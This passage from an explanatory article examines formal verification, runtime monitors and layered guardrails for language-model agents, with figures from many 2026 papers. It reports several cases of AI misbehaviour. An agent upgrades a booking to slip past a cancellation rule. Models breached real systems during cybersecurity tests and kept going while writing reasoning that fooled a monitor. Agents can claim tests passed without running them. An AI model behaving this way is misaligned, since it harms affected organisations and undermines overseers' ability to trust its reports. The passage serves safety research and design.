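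*Step.* Suppose the invariant holds before some action. There are four possibilities:

| Action | Manager's decision | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a secret | Allow | R and M are both yes, and L is still no |
| Read something public | Allow | Unchanged |
| Send outside while M is no | Allow | R is also no, because M equals R, so L stays no |
| Send outside while M is yes | Refuse | Unchanged |

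The invariant still holds in all four rows, so it holds after one action, then after two, and so on for a sequence of any length. Since the invariant includes "L is no", no sequence reaches the bad state.

The proof also exposes gaps in the policy. Suppose someone adds a search tool that can return secrets but forgets to make it update the manager's memory. A search could then change R to yes while M stays at no. The new row breaks the invariant, and a search followed by a send is a two-step counterexample.

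### From one rule to 24

Sistla and colleagues' full policy has 24 rules, plus lists of exempt files and websites. They proved seven properties of it by the same kind of induction in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Two of these are that data labelled secret at the start never leaves the local machine, and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model writes the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. If there is no proof, the language model looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the bad state.

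The Ames group's model of the Remote Agent could differ from the spacecraft's code, whereas Tether runs the same policy definition that its proof uses. But Tether could still be wrong about what a command does. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, monitors the command's requests to the operating system, and translates these into reads, copies and uploads. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent. The proof assumes that this translation omits nothing, and the evidence for that comes from randomised tests.

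The translation is deliberately cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Seventeen of the false alarms came from commands that opened confidential files without necessarily using their contents, such as a search through every file. Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When Sistla and colleagues gave it their policy, it stopped 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

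The perfect score applies only to runs whose actions Tether can model. It doesn't cover database operations, which are most of what a customer-service agent does, although Tether can be set to block them all. It also doesn't cover harm that depends on meaning, such as a bad edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. The team refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so it might do worse on new ones.

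*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies a policy by searching for counterexamples. The system describes each tool call with a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and where an argument came from. Before deployment, the Z3 solver looks for any combination of these facts in which the policy's decision would violate a stated safety requirement. The team revises the policy until none remain, then freezes it, and the frozen policy decides on every call. The search considers one decision at a time, so earlier events count only if one of the facts records them, for example an approval that is still outstanding. A language model supplies some of the facts, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If it gets one wrong, a verified policy can make the wrong decision, much as the platoon agent could act on a false belief.

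### Rules that are well formed but wrong

None of these proofs shows whether a formula correctly translates the company's policy. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the main bottleneck in the field. They cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A verifier cannot distinguish a well-formed mistranslation from a correct rule, so an agent can pass verification and still violate the policy.

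These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to today's customer-service agents, because they come from older models tested on a single benchmark of planning problems, not company policies. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence their lowest rating for certainty. But the problem occurs even when people check the output. While auditing their results, He and colleagues had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

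One of their examples suggests that a loophole may remain. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings, and GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify. He and colleagues call this a workaround the policy does not permit. Yet their formula for cancellations accepts any booking that an earlier lookup shows as business class, however it came to be in that class, and their formulas for changes to bookings allow upgrades. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would apparently satisfy all the formulas.

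Hand-written rules can be wrong too. Reddy and colleagues wrote a gate for changes to baggage and compared the calls it blocked with the correct solutions to the tasks. The gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made.

### What the log leaves out

A correct rule is useless if the log lacks the facts it refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly, a monitor for temporal-logic rules, to check recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. Each of their five general rules required approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money.

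On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. This happened because none of the benchmark's 6,899 runs contains an approval. The user speaks only once, at the beginning, so the approval condition never holds and the rules flag every action of a risky type. Approvals were almost as rare in the two other benchmarks. None of the three records real times, so a rule such as "the customer consented within the last 24 hours" can't be checked.

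This is a fault of the benchmarks, not an inherent limit. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and the customer gives permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

A richer log makes better rules possible. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged every transfer with one that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The test included only 25 harmless runs. The history also has to be trustworthy, so a monitor should accept a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent actually made. Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval,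 the source of the data, and the state before and after.

### Whether a blocked agent still finishes

Blocking a forbidden call prevents a mistake but doesn't resolve the customer's request. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a 2026 study of two open-weight models on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents tried others and got stuck. Dantas and colleagues call this gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely the "verifier tax". They give the evidence their lowest rating because it comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

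Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on the airline tasks. They put gpt-4o-mini behind four gates, which check each proposed call against the database and give a reason for every rejection. With the gates, the agent completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking helped because a forbidden change usually ruins the task. For example, if the agent wrongly cancels a booking, the final database is wrong whatever it does next.

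Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking rather than the conversation, and agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with it, compared with at most one in 16 without gates. Success in this task mostly depends on blocking the cancellation, because the booking should stay unchanged. In another task, the agent needed to find a permitted alternative, but the same gate repeatedly blocked its calls and it failed all five attempts.

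On the retail tasks, the tools already refuse forbidden calls, so gates added little. Completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in a gate.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the agent can find a permitted route after a block. Soteria supplies one in the plan. Agent-C, another system in the survey, restricts the model as it writes a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

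The reason given for a rejection may help as much as the block itself, and Reddy and colleagues didn't test the two separately. They also wrote the gates and evaluated them on the same tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but they haven't repeated that experiment. The guarantee is also weaker because they chose to let a call through when a gate crashes. This keeps a programming error from blocking customers, but it can also allow a forbidden cancellation.

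## A care robot: combining the failure probabilities of three layers

A verified policy can still make a wrong decision if a language model gives it a wrong fact, and nobody can prove that the model never will. A **probabilistic contract** allows for this by requiring a layer's guarantee to hold with at least a given probability, such as 99%, if the layer's assumption holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks around a language-model agent, each with such a contract, and combines their probabilities into one for the whole system. It is a position paper without experiments, and its example is an imaginary robot in a home for elderly people.

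### Three checks on one plan

A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on each resident's hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan. The model is the agent layer, and the controllers for the wheels and arm are the control layer. The manager layer consists of three checks, which Bensalem and colleagues call the user, operational and functional layers:

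| Check | Question | Information it uses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan check (user layer) | Does the plan match the request and obey the rules? | The request, the rules and the caregiver's permissions | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water, or that crosses a bathroom with the cameras on |
| World check (operational layer) | Does the robot's certification cover this situation? | The above, plus sensor readings | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor |
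| Motion check (functional layer) | Is the robot moving safely right now? | The above, plus the robot's actual path and motor commands | Stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force as it hands over the water |

The layers pass limits downwards, where the strictest one applies, and report problems upwards. For example, when someone has moved the furniture in Room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the motion check reports the obstacle so that the robot can get a new plan.

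As in the patrol vehicle's contracts, each check's guarantee supplies the next check's assumption. The world check assumes that the plan visits only permitted rooms. The motion check assumes that the robot is in a certified situation and below its speed limit. A check fails when its guarantee is false, for example when the plan check approves a plan that breaks a rule. Rejecting a good plan doesn't count as a failure, so the failure probabilities don't measure whether the robot delivers water.

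### Why checking the plan is not enough

The argument for three layers has three premises:

1. The plan check must come before the robot acts and use only what is known before the robot observes the world, because physical actions are hard to undo.
2. Whether the robot's certification covers the situation depends on the real world, which the robot can't know until it reads its sensors.
3. Whether the robot moves safely depends on its path, which doesn't exist until it moves.

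Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Suppose the robot has the same plan on two days, but Room 15 is open on Monday and closed on Tuesday. A check that uses only the plan must produce the same result on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. Similarly, two runs with the same plan in the same surroundings can end differently if the motors respond differently. Therefore, no check of the plan alone can guarantee all three kinds of safety, however good its rules are.

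Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that two checks are also too few. They consider merging each possible pair:

- **Plan and world:** If the merged check runs before the robot reads its sensors, it must guess the state of the world or block nearly everything. If it runs afterwards, it violates premise 1.
- **World and motion:** The motion controller needs a fixed decision that the situation is within the robot's certification. A merged check would keep revising this decision as the robot moved.
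- **Plan and motion:** Part of the work comes before the robot moves and part while it is moving. The merged check would have to do one and then the other, which Bensalem and colleagues count as two layers with a hidden boundary.

The case against merging the plan check with the world check is weak, because a robot can read its sensors and run both checks together before it moves, when it hasn't yet done anything irreversible. The airline gates likewise checked the rules and the database together before a tool ran. Premise 1 rules out a merged check only because it bans sensor readings from the plan check, and the difficulty of undoing actions doesn't justify that ban.

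The case against merging world and motion is also not entirely clear. In the proposed design, the world check keeps running while the robot moves, so its decision can change too.

Counting hidden boundaries makes the claim very hard to refute, because any single program that makes all three checks at the right times counts as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues' practical reason for this is that an auditor can't measure the failure rate of a check buried inside a larger one. This is a good reason to keep the checks separate, but it doesn't show that a robot with fewer components would be less safe.

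### A rival minimum of four

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, argues that the minimum is four layers. The setting is different, with many agents competing for the same resources:

- The **atomic layer** makes each decision and its effect a single step, so that nothing can change in between.
- The **enforcement layer** applies limits based on what each agent has already done.
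- The **behaviour layer** looks for gradual changes in how an agent acts.
- The **allocation layer** shares access fairly among the people or organisations that control the agents.

The four guarantees are atomicity (nothing changes between a decision and its effect), detection of changed behaviour, fairness, and resistance to anyone who creates extra agents to get a larger share. According to Fernandez's theorem, three layers cannot provide all four guarantees if they have finite memory and exchange only limited summaries.

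To test this, Fernandez ran 160 trials, 20 for each of eight combinations of layers. With all the layers, the system met every guarantee in every trial. Without the behaviour layer, it never met the guarantee about changed behaviour, and without the allocation layer, it was never fair. These two failures are unsurprising, since each guarantee describes the job of the missing layer.

Removing the atomic layer is a better test, and its result doesn't support the theorem. Fernandez's text says the other three layers passed all four guarantees, but the results table gives 0.95 for atomicity, or one failure in 20 trials. Fernandez calls the result a coincidence of the workload, not a counterexample. The enforcement layer makes the same decisions on well-formed requests, but the theorem also covers an attacker who changes something between the decision and its effect.

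If so, the experiment didn't test whether the atomic layer is necessary. The explanation also conflicts with other rows of the table. Two smaller combinations had the enforcement layer but not the atomic one, and both failed the atomicity guarantee in every trial.

The two papers give different minimum numbers of layers because their requirements differ. Fernandez's guarantees don't cover physical motion, and Bensalem and colleagues consider only one agent. Neither paper establishes a minimum for agents in general, because the number of layers a system needs depends on what its designers want to guarantee and what they count as a separate layer.

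### From three probabilities to one

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the plan, world and motion guarantees hold. The robot is safe in a run if all three hold. The probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, because the sum counts every unsafe run at least once. Therefore

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.97. This is true however the failures are related, but the exact value depends on how much they overlap:

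| Relation between failures | Probability of a safe run | Unsafe runs in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never in the same run | 0.97 | 300 |
| Independent | 0.99³ ≈ 0.9703 | about 297 |
| Always in the same run | 0.99 | 100 |

The chain rule of probability gives the exact value in every case:

P(safe) = P(plan holds) × P(world holds, given plan) × P(motion holds, given plan and world)

Suppose all three factors are 0.99. Out of 10,000 runs, the plan guarantee holds in 9,900. The world guarantee also holds in 99% of those, or 9,801, and the motion guarantee in 99% of those, or about 9,703. The calculation doesn't assume the guarantees are independent, because each percentage covers only runs where the earlier guarantees held.

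This suits contracts well, since a contract's guarantee applies only when its assumption holds. It also means that engineers must be clear about whether each 0.99 is a rate over all runs, which lets them guarantee only 0.97, or a rate over runs in which the earlier guarantees held, which lets them guarantee 0.9703. The gap is small here but grows as the layers become less reliable. With three layers at 0.8, the figures are 0.40 and 0.512.

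Bensalem and colleagues also state that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a gap in another. This is true only of large gaps. In the paper's example, the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which gives a lower bound of 0.77. If the world check drops from 0.90 to 0.88, raising the plan check from 0.95 to 0.97 restores that bound. If the world check drops to 0.75, no improvement elsewhere can raise the total above 0.75, because the robot can't be safer than its least reliable check.

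### An upper bound labelled as a lower one

The simple bound counts a run twice if two checks fail in it. Engineers who know how often each pair of checks fails together can correct for this. Bensalem and colleagues do so by adding all three pairs back, in a formula they call B2:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(plan and world fail) + P(plan and motion fail) + P(world and motion fail)

B2 is an upper bound on safety, though they present it as a lower bound. Suppose that all three checks fail together in 10% of runs and that none fails otherwise. Each guarantee then holds with probability 0.9, so the simple bound is 0.7. Each pair fails together with probability 0.1, so B2 adds 0.3 and reaches 1.0. The true probability that all three guarantees hold is 0.9. The simple bound subtracts the failing runs three times and B2 adds them back three times, so B2 counts them as safe.

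B2 leaves out the last term of the exact formula, which subtracts the probability that all three layers fail. Adler, Karp and Ross (2025) explain in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* that cutting such a formula short gives an upper or lower bound, depending on where it stops. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) lists the version that stops after the pairs as a lower bound on the probability that at least one layer fails, so B2 is an upper bound on safety.

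Adding back only the two largest pair probabilities gives a valid lower bound. Whenever all three checks fail, the least likely pair fails too, so a triple failure can't be more probable than that pair. Leaving out the smallest pair therefore removes at least as much as the exact formula would subtract for a triple failure. In the example, the bound is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is the exact value. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) credits the general version to Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982). For more than three layers, the general version considers sets of pairs that connect all the layers without forming a loop, and adds back the set with the largest total.

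The mistake is visible in the paper's own figures for the care robot. They assume that each pair of checks fails together in 2% of runs, and all three in 0.4%:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Simple lower bound | 0.770 |
| Corrected bound, with the two largest pairs | 0.810 |
| Exact value from the overlaps | 0.826 |
| B2 | 0.830 |
| Chain-rule product | 0.857 |

B2 is higher than the exact value, which is impossible for a lower bound. The chain-rule product should also be exact, but it doesn't match 0.826 because its inputs contradict the others. One of its inputs is that the world guarantee holds in 94% of runs with a good plan. Both guarantees then hold in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of runs, so at least one fails in 10.7%. Their separate failure rates add to 15%, so they fail together in 4.3% of runs, not 2%. With an overlap of 2%, the last two factors would be about 0.916 and 0.949, and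 the product would be 0.826.

Bensalem and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative, and both the simple bound and the chain rule are sound. But a certifier who relied on B2 could approve a robot that was less safe than its certificate stated.

### When shared failures help and when they hurt

All three of the care robot's checks have to work for a run to be safe, so the same number of failures leaves more runs safe when the failures coincide than when they are spread over different runs.

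Redundant barriers, by contrast, all guard against the same problem, so harm occurs only if every one of them misses it. Suppose three barriers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they miss independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of dangerous actions get through, but if they all miss the same ones, 10% do.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that the true risk rises when checks fail together more often. This is true for redundant barriers, but in their design the risk falls, provided each check's overall failure rate stays the same. The warning would apply to their robot if a shared fault also made each check fail more often.

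The calculation uses 0.94 instead of 0.90 for the world check in runs with a good plan, in the hope that a good plan check will make the world check easier. However, the world check can do better than its average on good plans only if it does worse on bad ones. The figures imply that when the plan guarantee fails, the world guarantee also fails in 86% of runs. The gain from filtering out bad plans is therefore the same thing as the correlation between the two guarantees' failures.

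A real robot would have both arrangements. Only the plan check covers the rule about cameras in bathrooms, so no other check would catch a violation it misses. But if the world check fails to detect that a corridor is too dark, the motion check may still prevent a collision.

### One model behind several checks

Using one language model for several checks can turn redundant barriers into a single barrier. Suppose the model misreads the rest period and plans a visit while a resident is asleep. If the same model then checks the plan against the rules, it may well misread the rest period again and approve the visit.

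Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the motion check on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model, and using different language models for the other checks. They expect the different language models to help only partly, because the leading models are trained on much of the same data and every check examines the same plan.

Incidents in 2026 showed how one false assumption can weaken several barriers. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, they also ran without the safeguards used in the released products. Omitting those safeguards is reasonable only if the test environment is isolated, so the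 same error removed both the isolation and the justification for running without them.

The tests at different companies were not independent either. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, tests by the same vendor, Irregular, led to breaches at all four companies. In The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular calls Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

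The false assumption explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly why they kept going. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment revised this, finding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. For the most worrying incident, Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

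The model's reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews an agent's actions afterwards together with its written reasoning. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other monitors, which Anthropic had recently built to stop escapes from test environments as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Multiplying the failure rates of the agent and the first monitor would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

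### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

Estimating a failure rate is simple if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a check failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 299 runs in a row without a failure would be just under 5%, so that many clean runs would be fairly good evidence for a success rate of at least 0.99. Showing that two redundant barriers fail together less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean runs.

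Uncertainty also accumulates across layers. If each estimate of 0.99 could be too high by 0.01, the guaranteed value for the robot falls from 0.97 to 0.94. If each estimate comes with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are right may be as low as 85%, by the same reasoning as the simple bound.

Language-model agents make this harder because each step depends on what came before, so 300 steps in one run don't count as 300 independent trials. Engineers must also repeat the measurements whenever they replace the model. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that deal with some of these problems, but none that handles dependent steps, several different layers and a shared model at once. They therefore describe their formulas as targets for certification, not as certificates ready for use.

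Little suitable data exists for these estimates. Bensalem and colleagues base the 0.90 for the world check partly on a study of language models that had to recognise questions outside their assigned subject. The models missed 12.24% of such questions when users asked them directly, and 70.72% when the questions were disguised. The researchers assume a purpose-built check would do better, but judging whether a corridor is too dark is a very different task. Even if the figures were right, a probability of 0.857 would mean that about one run in seven broke at least one guarantee.

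An average failure rate can also hide much higher rates under particular conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. That is about one run in 70 million, but all seven came from one vendor's misconfigured tests. When Anthropic simulated a similar test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behaviour. Even so, the average rate was a poor guide to behaviour when the assumption of isolation was false.

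An ordinary contract gives no guarantee in that situation. Bensalem and colleagues propose more robust contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. For example, a corridor a little darker than the certified limit might slightly reduce the probability of safe motion. This requires a way to measure the size of a violation, which exists for light and speed but not yet for the meaning of a plan. The approach also suits assumptions that can be slightly wrong, unlike the assumption that a test environment is isolated, which is false if the environment has an open internet connection.

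## Teams of language-model agents: verifying the coordinator

The care robot has only one language-model agent, but many systems divide a job among several. A coordinator splits the job into parts, assigns each part to an agent and combines the results. These agents make up the agent layer. The coordinator is a manager, like the platoon's leader, because it decides which agent does what and often which results to accept.

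A coordinator can be an ordinary program or another language model. A model checker can search the explicit steps of a program, but a language-model coordinator has no such steps and is as hard to verify as the agents it directs.

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, describe systems in which language models coordinate the work by choosing the next agent, managing shared memory and turning decisions into tool calls. Such teams can pass a task round in circles or stall while agents wait for approvals. One agent can also rely on another's unsupported claim. Engineers can still put ordinary code around the coordinator, for instance to restrict each role to a list of permitted actions. To detect stalls, Paduraru and colleagues suggest adding up the unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. If the total never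 falls during a set number of steps and the run hasn't ended, the team is probably stuck. This check can detect a stall but can't prove that none will occur, and they have not yet published results.

### Letting the agents reply anything

When the coordinator is a program, engineers can verify it without knowing how the agents behave. *AgentVerify* (2026) models the coordinating program as a finite-state machine in which the language model may return any answer. This over-approximates the language model's behavior, so safety properties proved this way also hold with the real model.

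Suppose a coordinator handles a programming task like this:

1. Give the task to an agent.
2. If the agent replies "done", run the tests. Otherwise, return to step 1.
3. If the tests pass, merge the change into the product. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A model checker tries every reply and every test result. It can prove

□ (merge → tests passed)

because the only way to reach a merge is through a passed test. It can't prove that the task ever ends, since the agent might never reply "done". If the coordinator gives up after five attempts, and each attempt has a time limit, the task always ends in either a merge or a failure. No change to the coordinator can guarantee a merge, because that depends on the agent.

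*AgentVerify* offers 23 templates for such properties. One requires human approval before a high-risk tool call. Another forbids deceptive replies to people and is harder to check, because the program's steps don't show whether a reply is deceptive.

The published evaluation is much narrower than the method, covering only recorded runs of one agent in 15 artificial scenarios rather than every run that the program allows. Accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for checking simple conditions before and after each action, a difference that could be due to chance. A version that monitored the agent as it ran scored only 6.7%, because many violations unfolded over more steps than it could track.

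Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used Dafny to verify the main loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that, whatever action the model returns, the loop reads files only inside a set folder, calls only approved tools and stays within a limit on the number of steps.

This proof covers four kinds of action. If one of them were "run any command", the proof would guarantee almost nothing. It also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through this loop. It leaves out concurrency, which is important for teams whose members work at the same time.

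### A completed task and a correct result

The example coordinator runs the tests itself, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that typical coordinators establish much less. They distinguish a coordination contract, which ensures that the agents followed the procedure to its end, from a verification contract, which ensures the result is right.

In one sketch of a typical coordinator, a task is complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. An agent could meet all three conditions with code that doesn't compile. In another sketch, a program accepts any report containing "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test.

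Model checking exposes this fault only if engineers choose the right property. Suppose the example coordinator looks for "tests: pass" in the agent's output instead of running the tests. If the property is "merge only after the tests pass", the model checker will find a run in which the agent writes those words, no test has passed and the coordinator merges the change. But the faulty coordinator satisfies the property "merge only after the agent reports a pass".

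Romanchuk and Bondar doubt that human approval can compensate for gaps in verification. They argue that if agents produce 200 changes a day and a reviewer can understand 20, the reviewer will approve most of the changes because the automated checks passed. They expect more checks to make this worse by drawing attention away from the code. Their argument, which they do not support with measurements, is plausible for tests, since tests can pass even when the code is wrong. It is less plausible for a check that proves the property the reviewer cares about.

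### VERDICT: agents write the contracts, a tool checks them

In *VERDICT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a team with this stronger kind of check. The team tries to prove that a C program has no runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or accessing invalid memory. The proof needs a contract for each function, or named piece of the program. A contract's precondition states what callers must ensure, and its postcondition states what the function guarantees in return. An ordinary program coordinates the work and gives each function its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract.

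In the paper's example, *main* asks *reverse* to reverse the list 1, 2, 3, and *reverse* does this by repeatedly calling *swap*, which exchanges two items. Earlier tools worked upwards from *swap*. VERDICT starts all three agents at once, and each guesses any contracts it needs that aren't ready. The agents then repair mismatches:

1. The contract for *reverse* at first requires only that the list's length is not negative. But *swap* requires both items to be in valid memory, which the proof tool can't establish. The agent for *reverse* therefore adds a precondition that the whole list is in valid memory.
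2. The coordinator sends the new contract up to the agent for *main*, which must now prove that its list meets this precondition.
3. *Main* needs the result to be 3, 2, 1, but *reverse* does not yet guarantee any order. The agent for *main* sends a demand down, and the agent for *reverse* adds the guarantee if it can prove it.

Each agent has a limited number of rounds, and each round has a time limit, so the process always ends, though not always with a complete proof.

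The soundness theorem applies to any group of functions. It assumes that when the process ends, every agent in the group is idle, has proved all its obligations and has no message waiting. All the properties to be proved in those functions then hold, provided that the preconditions are met for the group's entry functions, which are those that no other function in the group calls.

The argument for runtime errors resembles the one that showed circular contracts are valid for safety properties. When no messages are waiting, every proof uses the current contracts. If a run had a first error, the function where it occurred would have been called with its precondition satisfied, and all its completed calls would have met their guarantees. That function's own proof rules out an error under those conditions, so no first error can occur.

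The agents don't have to be reliable, because a proof tool, Frama-C/WP, checks every contract against the code. If an agent writes a false postcondition, the tool can't prove it, and the theorem's conditions are not met. An unreliable agent can therefore prevent a proof but can't produce a false one, as long as the tool is sound. Lin and colleagues also ran the tool separately on the finished programs, so their results don't depend on the coordinator's records.

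Because agents also write the preconditions, they could still pass an impossible requirement up to the program's entry function, where no caller has to meet it. The proof would then be valid but worthless, so somebody has to read the entry function's precondition.

### Results on a 20,000-line program

The largest test was a program that reads X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. It has 20,423 lines and 210 functions, with chains of calls up to 16 deep. The table compares VERDICT with two earlier tools, all using Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged over three runs:

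| Tool | Runtime-error goals proved | Specification goals proved | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 minutes |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 minutes |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 minutes |

The 100% does not mean that the whole program is proved free of runtime errors. Specification goals include the preconditions at each call, and a runtime-error goal may depend on a specification goal that remains unproved. The soundness theorem requires every obligation to be proved, so it did not yet cover the whole program. Lin and colleagues therefore claim a "near-complete" absence of runtime errors. This is still a large advance, because the original manual verification took months.

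On two smaller parts of the program, VERDICT proved 99.7% of specification goals when agents could send each other demands, and 81% when they couldn't. The method does not yet handle linked lists or trees. A program without runtime errors could also still accept a forged certificate.

In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle, which they call "agents propose, solvers verify". Their solver is a bounded model checker, so its results hold only within the bounds of each search.

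### Work that no tool can check

VERDICT requires a precise statement of the goal and a tool that can check the result without trusting the agents. Sorting a list and building a timetable with fixed rules meet both conditions. Writing a business proposal doesn't, because nobody can write a formula for good advice. A program that diagnoses patients partly meets them. Engineers can measure how many past cases it misses, but they can't prove how it will perform on future patients, and no tool can determine how many missed cases are acceptable to save money.

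A second language model could review the work instead, but if it is based on the same model that produced the work, it may make the same mistakes, as with the care robot's checks. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to criticise it.

### A team with nobody responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how teams of language-model agents behave. The teams' main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000, and discharging one costs $500.

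The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. To stay within $1,000, it can treat at most 14 patients, so it would catch at most half of the cases. The "safety score" is the share of sepsis cases caught, so it partly measures which goal the agents favour.

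One study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same language model. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the programmers couldn't message one another. There were about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. The team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points below with Opus 4.7 and 35 points below with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

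Several natural remedies did not reliably help:

- A group chat closed part of the gap for two models.
- Reviews of each module did not close it, whether the reviewers were the manager, other programmers or dedicated agents. Asking them to focus on safety made no reliable difference.
- Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. A safety specification written by the manager helped modestly on its own. Only both measures together reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level.

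To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed missed sepsis cases and tried to fix the problem. The next table shows how far each set-up beat the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours:

| Set-up | Advantage in points | After adjustment |
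| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to the others. The specification seems to work differently, by making each programmer more cautious. These percentages don't prove causation, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them.

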